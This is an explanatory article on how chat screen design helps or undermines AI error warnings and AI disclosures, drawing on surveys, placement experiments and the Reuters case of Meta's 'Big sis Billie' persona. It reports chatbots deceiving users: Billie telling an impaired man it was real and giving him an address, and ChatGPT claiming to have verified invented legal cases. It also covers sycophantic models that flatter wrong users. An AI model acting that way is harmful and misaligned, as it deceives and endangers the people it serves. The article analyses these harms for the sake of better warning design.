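# How chat interface design weakens or strengthens AI warnings

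## What chat products warn about, and how a screen can contradict it

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which generate text from patterns learned in training. Their output sometimes contains hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or that the source does not support. Users can also mistake the text for a person's writing. Companies therefore put two kinds of warning in their chat products. An error warning is a statement that answers may be wrong or that users should check them. An AI disclosure is a statement that the user is dealing with software, not a person.

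A warning that the user is talking to an AI and a warning that the AI can be wrong guard against different mistakes. A student who knows that ChatGPT is a program can still copy a false date from it, and a person who doubts much of what a new online acquaintance writes can still believe that the acquaintance is a real person. Often a single line of small print has to give both warnings, and it shares the screen with a name, a picture, a stream of new messages and sometimes a badge or a row of moving dots. Any of these can take the warning out of view or give the user a reason to disbelieve it.

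Many users already know what an error warning tells them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% reported that they check results at least some of the time, though the survey did not observe whether they did. Respondents disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes but rated instructions to verify results as helpful. If most users already know that a chatbot can be wrong, the practical use of an error warning is to remind them while a doubtful answer is on the screen, so its position and timing matter a good deal.

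### Where companies put the warnings

The usual places are these:

- Terms of service. Microsoft (2025) wrote in the terms of use for its Copilot chatbot that the product is "for entertainment purposes only" and that users should not rely on it for important advice. The same page opens by welcoming the reader to "your personal AI companion". Microsoft later confirmed that the entertainment wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.
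- Sign-up page. A company can show the statement once, next to the button that creates the account.
- First message. A notice stands at the top of a new conversation. Meta opened chats with its AI characters this way in 2025, as Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported for the news agency Reuters.
- Header. A short label stands beside or under the chatbot's name.
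- Footer. A line of small print runs below the box where the user types. *AI Disclaimers* (2024), a post on a personal blog, collected several, among them "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Its author found no explicit warning at all on two other services, Perplexity and Cohere.
- Inside an answer. The model itself generates the warning as part of its reply, for instance that it is not qualified to give medical advice.

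A persistent banner is a header or footer that stays fixed while the conversation moves. An in-conversation warning appears among the messages and scrolls away as new ones arrive. Users see terms and sign-up pages before they receive any answers. A warning inside an answer appears with the claim it concerns, but only if the model produces it, and models now do so less often in medicine. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that gave 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models from several developers, including OpenAI and Google, and found fewer such disclaimers than before. The researchers did not count mere advice to see a doctor, so the decline is in statements about the model's own limits.

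Companies do change these notices. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) reports that Google showed a small "Check important info" notice under the AI summaries in its search results in April 2025, and by November was testing a much larger one that advised users to check information in multiple places.

### From the screen to a decision to check

Researchers studied warnings on bottles, machines and chemicals long before chatbots existed. The psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues drew on that work to develop the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes it as a chain. A message leaves a source, travels through a channel and reaches a person, who must attend to it, comprehend it, reconcile it with existing attitudes and beliefs,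 and be motivated enough to change their behavior. Wogalter's 2006 version, which *Communicating Risks and Benefits* reproduces, divides attention into switching to the warning and staying with it, and adds memory to comprehension.

In a chat product, the company is the source of the warning and the screen is the channel. The user has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, remember it when it becomes relevant, and act on it. A failure at any stage blocks the ones after it.

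Whether people notice a warning depends on its size, contrast, colour, borders and the clutter around it. Wogalter and colleagues add that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the file cabinet that their task involved. In a chat, the hazard is a particular wrong answer, which may come forty messages after the notice. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined the labels shown in January 2026 by Anthropic's chatbot Claude and by Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters. Both labels used a small font, which makes them easier to miss.

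To make a warning understandable, Wogalter and colleagues recommend four components: a signal word such as CAUTION, a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and an instruction for avoiding it. The ChatGPT footer describes a hazard in very general terms and gives an instruction, but it has no signal word and mentions no consequences. Readers have to work out for themselves which information is important and how to check it. Some respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues asked how the companies expect them to double-check.

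A user can understand a warning and still decide that it does not apply. Some of those respondents had checked at first and then stopped as their trust grew. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that some users may read a disclaimer as a sign of openness or self-awareness and trust the system more because of it. This is a hypothesis from the introduction to an exploratory study, and it should be tested before anyone designs around it.

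A high recall score is weak evidence that a warning had any effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed policy questions with a chatbot and then answered questions about what they had seen beforehand. Of 494 participants who saw an AI label before the chat, 97.8% recalled it. Of 497 who saw a disclosure of the chatbot's persuasive intent, 79.1% recalled it. In a control group of 509 who saw no label, 29.5% reported having seen one, and 98% correctly answered that they had talked with an AI chatbot. So people can know they are talking with an AI without being shown a label, and can "remember" a label that was never there. The control group's 98% may not carry over to other settings, since a person who opens a research survey has less reason to expect a human than a person who opens a private message.

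The user must then act on the warning, which takes effort. Several respondents told Kelley and colleagues that they use AI to save time and that checking is an extra step. Eleven percent of those who answered the question said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but this habit misses any error that looks right.

A calculation with invented figures shows how losses at each stage add up. Suppose 1,000 people open a chat that has an error warning.

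| Stage | Share of those who reached it (invented) | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 50% | 500 |
| Understand it | 80% | 400 |
| Remember it when it matters | 50% | 200 |
| Act on it | 30% | 60 |

Six percent of people act on the warning, since 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06. Belief has no separate row, so the 30% covers both believing the warning and acting on it. With these numbers, rewriting the warning so that everyone who noticed it understood it would raise the result only to 7.5%, while making everyone notice it would raise the result to 12%. If new messages push the warning off the screen and the share who remember it drops from 50% to 25%, the result falls to 3% even with the same wording.

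The 6% would still overstate the warning's effect, because some of those 60 people would have checked anyway. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with users who saw no warning.

### Dark patterns and human-like cues

A dark pattern, also called deceptive design, is an interface that steers or misleads users into making choices or forming beliefs they otherwise would not. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) uses the term for interfaces that exploit psychological biases to push users toward harmful actions, while *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) adopts an older definition, in which the interface alters choices or the flow of information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, "regardless of designer intent". Including beliefs in the definition is useful when discussing warnings, because a misleading screen can harm users before they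 choose anything.

A human-like cue is any feature, such as a face, a name or a typing indicator, that leads people to respond to software as they would to a person. People can respond this way without being fooled. Gausen and colleagues summarise decades of experiments in which people were polite to computers, attributed personality to crude synthetic voices, and attributed stereotypically male or female expertise to a machine based on its voice. Human-like cues are not always dark patterns, since a name, for example, makes a product easier to talk about. They become a problem when they support a belief that the AI disclosure is meant to prevent.

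Rauh and colleagues counted such features in five popular companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, researchers followed a script through each app and annotated what they saw. Of 575 annotations, 171 concerned human-like design. The researchers traced 67 of these to the interface and 84 to text or other content from the model, and could not separate the two in the remaining 20. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Paradot's profiles list a job and a home city. Linky delivers messages from human users and AI characters without clearly distinguishing them. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how users respond, and the annotators sometimes disagreed about when a common design becomes manipulative.

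A design can contradict a warning without anyone intending it. Chat windows scroll to show the newest message, so a notice at the top scrolls out of view. A platform may create badges for public figures and later display them beside a chatbot. In December 2024, a reporter for The Verge found a Character.AI bot named "Therapist" whose tagline claimed a licence in cognitive behavioural therapy, next to a box warning that it was neither a real person nor a licensed professional (*Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*). Character.AI lets users write characters, so different people can write a tagline and the warning beside it. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) argues that designers often treat humanlikeness as a "nice to have" feature and give little thought to its effect.

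Other designs may be deliberate. Gausen and colleagues suggest that the small labels they captured may serve to preserve immersion while technically meeting transparency requirements, but a screenshot cannot show why a company chose a design. Evidence of intent comes from internal documents and the people who made the decisions. Whether the design misleads users is a separate question that requires evidence from users, preferably a comparison between people who saw the element and people who did not. A badge designed to mislead may not work, and a layout can mislead many users by accident.

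### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie"

The best-documented case of a screen contradicting its own warning ended in a death. On 14 August 2025, Reuters published Horwitz's investigation of the case, which drew on chat transcripts from the family and an internal Meta document.

Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old former chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. A stroke in 2017 had forced him to stop working, and Facebook became his main social outlet outside his family. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

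On Facebook Messenger he began exchanging messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona, meaning a character with a name, a picture and a manner of speaking. Users create most of the personas on Meta's platforms, but Meta made this one. The company had launched an earlier version in 2023, with the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner, as one of 28 AI characters. It withdrew the group within a year but kept a variant of Billie, with a stylised picture of another dark-haired woman and the same opening line, which introduces Billie as the user's older sister and confidante.

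Wongbandue's first message was "T", apparently a typo. The whole conversation is about a thousand words long. A notice at the top combined an AI disclosure with an error warning: "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." Billie's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen.

The screen still showed the letters "AI" under the name in smaller type, but it also showed a blue check mark beside the profile picture, a verification badge that Meta says is meant to signal that a profile is authentic. The conversation was at the top of his inbox, directly above his chats with family and with friends in Thailand. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that putting chatbots among direct messages, a place users have learned to treat as personal, "adds an extra layer of anthropomorphization".

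Wongbandue at first addressed Billie as a sister and invited her to visit. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. According to Horwitz, Wongbandue never expressed a wish for romantic role-play, but the chatbot began flirting and professed feelings beyond sisterly love. He suggested that they meet before going further. The chatbot proposed visiting him that weekend, and he offered to travel instead. He then asked several times whether she was real, and the chatbot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where she lived, it gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code.

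On 25 March he packed a suitcase. Linda suspected a scheme to rob him and tried to keep him at home by putting their daughter Julie on the phone, sending him on an errand and finally hiding his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He left at 8:45 p.m., hurrying to catch a train, and fell near a parking lot on a Rutgers University campus in New Brunswick, injuring his head and neck. He spent three days on life support and died on 28 March.

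When the family opened Messenger the day after the fall, Julie recognised the account as an AI. Linda replied, "It's a what?" An "AI" label informs only people who know what the letters stand for, so someone can see it and still not understand it.

Meta declined to comment on the death and did not address why it allows chatbots to tell users they are real people. It did say that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". Four months after Wongbandue died, Billie and other Meta personas still flirted with a Reuters reporter, often proposed meetings unprompted, and assured the reporter that they were real.

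The internal document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, ran to more than 200 pages and defined acceptable output for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots. Horwitz found no restriction in it on bots claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings in person. It also did not require accurate information, and one example permitted a reply that recommended healing crystals for advanced colon cancer. It allowed romantic conversation with children. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages on children erroneous and said the company had removed them after Reuters asked. Meta kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults.

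Current and former employees told Reuters that the policies reflected an emphasis on engagement. Two people described meetings in 2024 in which the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, scolded product managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on their account of the meetings. These accounts and the standards are evidence about Meta's priorities, and they make it hard to treat "I'm REAL" as output that Meta's rules forbade and its engineers failed to catch. They do not show that anyone at Meta put the notice at the top of the chat so that it would disappear, or chose the check mark to outweigh the letters below it.

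The case is limited evidence of the design's effect. Wongbandue was cognitively impaired, and another adult might have read the same screen correctly. The scrolling notice, the badge, the small label, the inbox and the chatbot's replies all reached him together, so the transcript cannot show how much each contributed to the result, or whether he ever read the notice. Two public registers list the death but add no independent evidence. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) calls it a direct consequence of the system's outputs, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" and relies on the Reuters account.

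He kept asking the chatbot whether it was real, which suggests he was still unsure even though the badge and the label had been in front of him throughout. His daughter told Reuters that if the chatbot had not claimed to be real, that "would probably have deterred him" from believing that someone in New York was waiting for him.

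## Where the warning sits: scrolling, footers and hidden text

A chat window has a fixed frame, with the chatbot's name at the top and the typing box at the bottom, and a column of messages that scrolls between them. Each new message appears at the bottom of the column and pushes older ones up, eventually out of sight. A persistent banner is part of the frame and stays visible, while a warning inside the conversation scrolls away with the messages around it.

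### How soon a notice scrolls away

It takes very little conversation to push a notice off the screen. Call the height of the visible column H and the average height of a message h, and suppose that n messages have followed a warning at the top. Those messages take up n × h. When that reaches H, they fill the view on their own and the whole warning is above the top edge:

n × h ≥ H

In a chat view 600 pixels high with messages of 100 pixels each (both illustrative figures), the sixth message after the warning pushes it completely out of view. A taller warning disappears at the same point, because it is hidden once the messages below it fill the view. If a phone's keyboard leaves only 350 pixels visible, the fourth message is enough to hide the warning.

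A single long answer can also push a notice at the top out of view. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patient questions to four models in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. The average answer ran from 215 words for Claude Sonnet 4 to 785 for Grok 3. Assuming ten words and 24 pixels per line, again only for illustration, Grok's average answer fills 79 lines, or 1,896 pixels, which is more than three screens. Claude's fills 528 pixels, just short of one screen, but the patient's question takes up space too. Even the low-urgency questions, the shortest group, averaged 61 words, which adds 168 pixels. So even with Claude, a notice at the top would be out of view after a single question and answer.

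The user can scroll back up to the notice, but has to remember it is there. When an app reopens an old conversation at its newest message, a returning user does not see the notice.

### Positions in current products

The main products put their warnings in very different places. Because companies change these screens, each row holds only for its date.

| Product | Date | Warning and position |
|---|---|---|
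| ChatGPT | 2024 | Error warning in a footer under the typing box; stays in view |
| Claude | January 2026 | Label in a small font |
| Character.AI | January 2026 | Label in a small font |
| Meta's AI characters | 2025 | Combined notice at the top of the chat, which scrolls away; small "AI" under the name, which stays |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2025 | Advice against relying on it, in the terms of use, outside the chat |
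| Google AI Overviews | February 2026 | Health warning at the end of the expanded summary, after a click |

A footer keeps a warning in view more reliably than the other positions, but staying in view is not enough. ChatGPT has had a footer warning since at least 2023. *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (Willison, 2023) quotes it as saying that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". A lawyer had just submitted to a court a set of cases that ChatGPT had invented, and many people argued that the lawyer should have read the warning, which was on every page. Willison thought the wording far too mild, because ChatGPT had also claimed that it had double-checked one of the cases and that the case was in legal databases, which it had no means of searching.

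A single fixed line has to suit every answer, from a birthday poem to a drug dose, so it cannot name the particular hazard. *Users Need to Know When They're Doing Factual Research*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, discusses the later footer, which drops the list of people, places and facts and adds an instruction to check important information. The post objects that this wording still suggests isolated slips, when ChatGPT had filled gaps with plausible assumptions several times in one conversation. OpenAI gives a fuller account on separate web pages, which users have to leave the conversation to read. *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists fabricated quotes, studies and citations among the possible errors and adds that the model may express high confidence in a wrong answer. *Responsible and safe use* advises users to check health, legal and financial matters with a qualified expert.

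ChatGPT's earliest users saw a longer warning before they could start. *Appendix 2*, a supplement hosted by the publisher Springer Nature, preserves the introductory screens. One of them warned of incorrect or misleading information and biased content, and added, "It is not intended to give advice." It disappeared when the user clicked "Next." A screen like this briefly holds users' attention because they have to dismiss it to continue, but it appears before they have any answers to doubt.

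Willison proposed putting the warning beside the answer it concerned, in a visibly different style so that nobody would take it for the model's own words. A request for legal precedents, for example, would bring up a notice that ChatGPT is very likely to invent realistic cases. He guessed that such a system might need hundreds of warnings, plus a language model to decide when each should appear. Two months later he found that Claude had begun to do something similar. When he asked it to summarise a web page that did not exist, a tip appeared directly above the invented summary: "Claude can't visit links. Responses may contain hallucination." Such a tip scrolls away with its answer, but this matters much less than it does for a notice at the top, because the reader sees the tip and the answer together.

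Someone using voice mode with their phone in a pocket can't see a footer, so the company must either speak the warning or rely on text the user saw earlier. A spoken warning lasts a few seconds, and users can't glance back at it. It may still work. Reis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on conversational assistants in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

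### Google's health warning behind "Show more"

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google generates above its search results. Long ones first show only the opening and a "Show more" button. In February 2026 the Guardian examined where Google put its health warning, in an article that the Irish Examiner also ran as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. Google showed no warning when users first received medical advice. The warning appeared only after they clicked "Show more", below all the additional advice and in a smaller, lighter font. It told users to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis and ended, "AI responses may include mistakes."

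Google did not deny any of this. A spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews do not encourage people to seek professional advice, and that besides the disclaimer, the summaries frequently mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate". This answers a slightly different complaint, because an accurate summary might also include advice like "See a doctor if the pain continues", and such advice gives the reader no reason to doubt the sentence before it.

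Many readers will miss a warning that appears only after a click. If one reader in five clicked (an invented figure), four in five would never see the warning, however well Google had worded it. The same problem affects text behind an information icon. Sonali Sharma, a Stanford researcher, told the Guardian she thought the summary itself discourages clicking, because a complete-looking answer at the top of the page reassures people that they need not read on. This is plausible, but the Guardian did not measure how many people click or what they do afterwards. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the warning to come first, in the same size of type as everything else.

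In January, Google had already removed its AI summaries for two questions about normal liver test results after Guardian reporting, according to Gizmodo's *Google pulls some health related AI Overviews*. In August, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses* that Google was testing a version that shows a much fuller answer without a click. This design would remove the click as a filter, but it would also put more text above a warning placed at the very end. In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* that the "AI Overview" label, Google's AI disclosure, was missing from some summaries on desktop computers but still appeared on mobile.

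### Warnings inside medical answers

A warning that the model writes into its answer takes up no space in the surrounding interface and needs no click, but whether it appears depends on the model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) examined medical disclaimers in answers from models released between 2022 and 2025. The paper lists 17 models for the text questions, though trade press coverage in 2025 gave the number as 15. The researchers collected 500 common health questions from search data and symptom checkers, 100 in each of five categories, and asked each model every question three times. They counted an answer as containing a disclaimer only if it stated outright that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

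The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. No answers from GPT-4.5 or Grok 3 included one.

Disclaimers clearly became less common, but the 2022 baseline is uncertain because it comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included them in 80.7% of its mental health answers and only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety. For medical images, the researchers report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure is inconsistent with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the mammograms and skin photographs. Averaging the four 2025 models equally, a method that reproduces the published figure for text, gives about 10% for images, which is still a fall of about half.

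Sharma and colleagues also reached the models through programming interfaces rather than through the apps that patients use, so they could not see any warnings that companies add on screen.

Later studies report rates from 11% to 97%, largely because they count different things. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models, with each case written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, typed questions about back pain into ten chatbots in a web browser, as a patient would. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examines how three older models interpreted children's hip X-rays.

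| Study | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flathers and colleagues | Statement that the model is an AI, not a doctor or not qualified | 11% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Advice to consult a professional | 85% |
| Reis and colleagues | Advice to consult a professional | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any medical disclaimer, including "for reference only; please consult a professional doctor" | 82.8% for text, 28% for images |
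| *Potential and Pitfalls* | Statement that the model cannot give medical advice or a diagnosis | 60% to 97%, depending on the model |

On these figures, advice to see a doctor is therefore still close to universal. Statements about the model's own limits are rarer, and their frequency depends heavily on how someone asks. The clearest example is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of mental health answers for Sharma and colleagues but in only 12% when Flathers and colleagues wrote to it as a patient. Because the two studies used different questions, the difference between them should not be read as a trend.

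Comparisons are safer when the models answer the same questions. Flathers and colleagues found that patients received the disclaimer in 62% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro but 1% from the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91%, and the later Qwen 3.8 Max in 4%. But Grok 4.6 still gave it in 40%, Claude models had rarely given it in any version, and the researchers found no clear pattern across developers or generations. Twenty-one of the 41 models included it in fewer than 2% of answers. Users have no way of knowing which developers' models have largely stopped giving the warning.

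Sharma and colleagues found that the models that were better at reading the images gave fewer disclaimers. Nobody outside the companies knows why. The companies may have decided that these models needed fewer disclaimers, or the pattern may be a side effect of training for fluent answers.

### Experiments on placement

Counts of warnings show where they appear, but there is much less evidence on whether their position changes what people do. The most direct test is in *The Transparency Trap*, by Neil Todkar. Fifty-two people read short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine or AI and gave 378 usable sets of ratings. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer, a disclaimer in ordinary type at the end, one in bold at the end, or a banner above the text. Participants then rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly).

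| Placement | Mean reported influence |
|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 3.12 |
| Small text at the end | 3.23 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |
| Bold text at the end | 3.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that placement makes no difference. People who saw no disclaimer (first row) rated its influence at 3.12, above the middle of the scale, so the question measured something other than a disclaimer's effect. The sample was also small. A rough calculation that treats all ratings as independent puts the gap between bold text and no disclaimer at between −0.1 and 0.6 points, a range that includes both no effect and a fairly large one.

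The materials also made an effect harder to find. The paragraphs were about 80 to 110 words long and nothing accumulated below them, so no warning could scroll away as it does in a chat. After a pilot, Todkar removed the red border around the top banner because it was visually distracting, but that border may have been what would have made people look. Participants also didn't have to decide anything and had no chance to check a fact.

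For the paragraphs about AI, the top banner scored 3.11 and no disclaimer scored 3.12. Todkar sees a hint of "banner blindness" here, the habit of ignoring whatever looks like a standard notice, but a difference of 0.01 cannot support that. People may well stop noticing a line that never changes, though a study would need to expose them to it repeatedly to show this.

Eye tracking would at least show whether people look at a warning. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes a laboratory study that tracked the eyes of people recruited from a university campus as they read AI-assisted news articles. An article stays in place while someone reads it, so the results would apply better to a chat footer than to a notice that scrolls. A useful experiment on chat would randomly assign people to a scrolling notice, a footer or a warning beside the answer, plant an error some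 way into the conversation, and record who looks at the warning, who checks the answer and who acts on the error. Asking people afterwards what they saw would be unreliable, because some of them remember labels that were never there.

### The case for small warnings

Designers have reasons for keeping warnings small. Every line that stays on screen leaves less room for the conversation. On the illustrative 600-pixel view, a one-line banner of 30 pixels takes up 5%, and a health warning of three lines at 24 pixels each takes up 12%. On a phone with the keyboard open and 350 pixels left, the same health warning takes up about a fifth of what the user can see. A larger warning also competes with everything else on the screen, including links to sources that might help the user check the answer.

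General reminders can also annoy people. Respondents to the survey by Kelley and colleagues showed their dislike of them by marking sample notices with two virtual highlighters, one for words they liked or found helpful and one for words they did not. "Verify the results" drew about four favourable marks for each unfavourable one. Kelley and colleagues advise companies not to show regular users the same statement about mistakes at every prompt, though they add that beginners may need it more often. Google, which co-sponsored the survey, makes AI products, and the wording people like is not necessarily the wording that makes them check. Still, people have a reason to ignore a notice that irritates them every day.

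Microsoft's designers are cautious for another reason, which is that measures to reduce over-reliance can backfire. They give this warning in *Hugging Chat*, an entry in their library of examples about a chatbot whose screen in February 2024 carried the line "Generated content may be inaccurate or false". They present the line as one such measure and say companies should test these measures with their actual users.

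These are good arguments against a large banner over every answer, but a much weaker defence of Google's health warning, which appeared at the end of a page that scrolls anyway. One more line at the top would have taken up very little space. Google tested a much larger notice in November 2025, which suggests that there was room for it.

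## What warnings change when they stay in view

A user can read a warning, have it in view for a whole conversation and still act on a wrong answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on what people do when a chatbot gives them false information, with a focus on chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer on their own behalf. They separate three outcomes that studies often run together:

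- Doubt, which they call skepticism, means recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking.
- Checking, or verification, means comparing the answer with at least one other source. A user can check and still miss the error.
- Reliance means that the answer affects the user's decision.

Suppose an airline's chatbot gives the wrong refund rule. One traveller suspects a mistake but books anyway, because the official policy is hard to find. Another finds the policy, misreads it and books too. A third ignores everything chatbots write, and so avoids this error but also loses the benefit of their correct answers. A warning that made more people act like the third traveller would lower reliance on chatbots without helping anyone tell good answers from bad ones.

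Most studies measure whether people rely on an answer, but not whether they first doubted or checked it. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, while six examine checking and two examine doubt. When a warning leaves reliance unchanged, a study that measures only reliance usually cannot show whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it without checking, or checked and found no errors.

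The review concludes that general warnings about possible errors are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions reviewed. Source citations and descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. The evidence on general warnings is limited, since only three of the 18 studies tested one. Two of these used the wording of ChatGPT's footer and found no effect on reliance. In the third, by Bo and colleagues, 400 people solved logic problems and made numerical estimates with AI advice, and one group saw a disclaimer that stayed on the screen. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the disclaimer and two other interventions reduced over-reliance in some versions of the task, but people generally did not get better at deciding when to follow the advice. In some conditions, they became more confident after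 deciding badly.

### A banner above a flattering chatbot

The largest test of a persistent banner concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the conflict. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning could prevent this.

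They recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of 2,610. To qualify, a person had to have been through a dispute of a particular kind, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each participant discussed their own dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. The conversations differed only in the banner above them:

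- One group saw no banner.
- One saw an AI disclosure: "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- One saw a flattery warning, which identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- One saw the flattery warning followed by a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and then their own position in the dispute. They answered one question about whether their behaviour had been right or wrong, and responded to three statements that measured their willingness to repair the conflict, including "I should apologize for what happened."

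| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | No significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Flattery warning | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Flattery warning with harms | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Each figure is a Cohen's d, the difference between a group's average score and the average for people who saw no banner, divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. Moral trust was scored from 0 to 7. If people without a banner averaged 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 (both invented figures), a d of −0.18 would put the average under the flattery warning at 4.5 − 0.18 × 1.5 = 4.23, about a quarter of a point lower. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small.

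The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on any measure. Both flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot's performance less, see it as less objective and say they were less likely to use it again. The one that mentioned harms also made people rate the quality of its answers lower. But neither warning made people feel less understood, validated or cared for, and neither reliably changed their belief that they had been right or their willingness to make amends.

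"Not reliably" is more accurate here than the stronger "not at all". Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set d = 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. The results rule out an improvement of that size in willingness to repair from the AI disclosure and from the warning with harms. But the uncertainty ranges for the two flattery warnings extend to a reduction of 0.19 or 0.20 in people's belief that they were in the right, so a small benefit remains possible there. The distinction between what people thought of the chatbot and how much it influenced them is also less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The drop of 0.11 in performance trust is statistically significant and the drop of 0.09 in belief of being right is not, yet they are almost the same size. The contrast is much clearer between moral trust, which fell, and willingness to repair, which hardly changed.

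Every participant talked with the flattering model, so the experiment cannot show how much of the flattery's effect a banner removed. Measuring that would require a comparison group that talked with a model that did not flatter. Even on the most favourable reading of the results, putting this warning above every chat would change users' judgement of their own conduct very little.

A second study, Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), tested warning labels on political discussions and found a similar result. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, a flattering model made people overconfident in their political knowledge and beliefs, and the labels did not reduce this effect. The summary contains no figures, so the study supports Ibrahim and colleagues' own result in direction only.

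### ChatGPT's own notice

Most error warnings concern facts rather than flattery. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the notice that ChatGPT displays under its typing box. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each of which fitted two diagnoses. For each case, students chose one diagnosis, read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct, and could then switch. One group saw the notice prominently displayed, and the other did not.

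Students switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, which compares the odds of switching in the two groups, runs from 0.46 to 2.59. Given the 15.3% rate without the notice, that corresponds to a rate of roughly 8% to 32% with it, so the notice could have halved or doubled the switching rate.

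Because both diagnoses fitted each case, a student who switched had not necessarily made a mistake. The trial therefore measured reliance, not over-reliance, and a useful warning might have made students think harder without changing how often they switched. There is faint evidence of this among students who kept their first diagnosis. Of those who saw the notice, 60% explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who did not see it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

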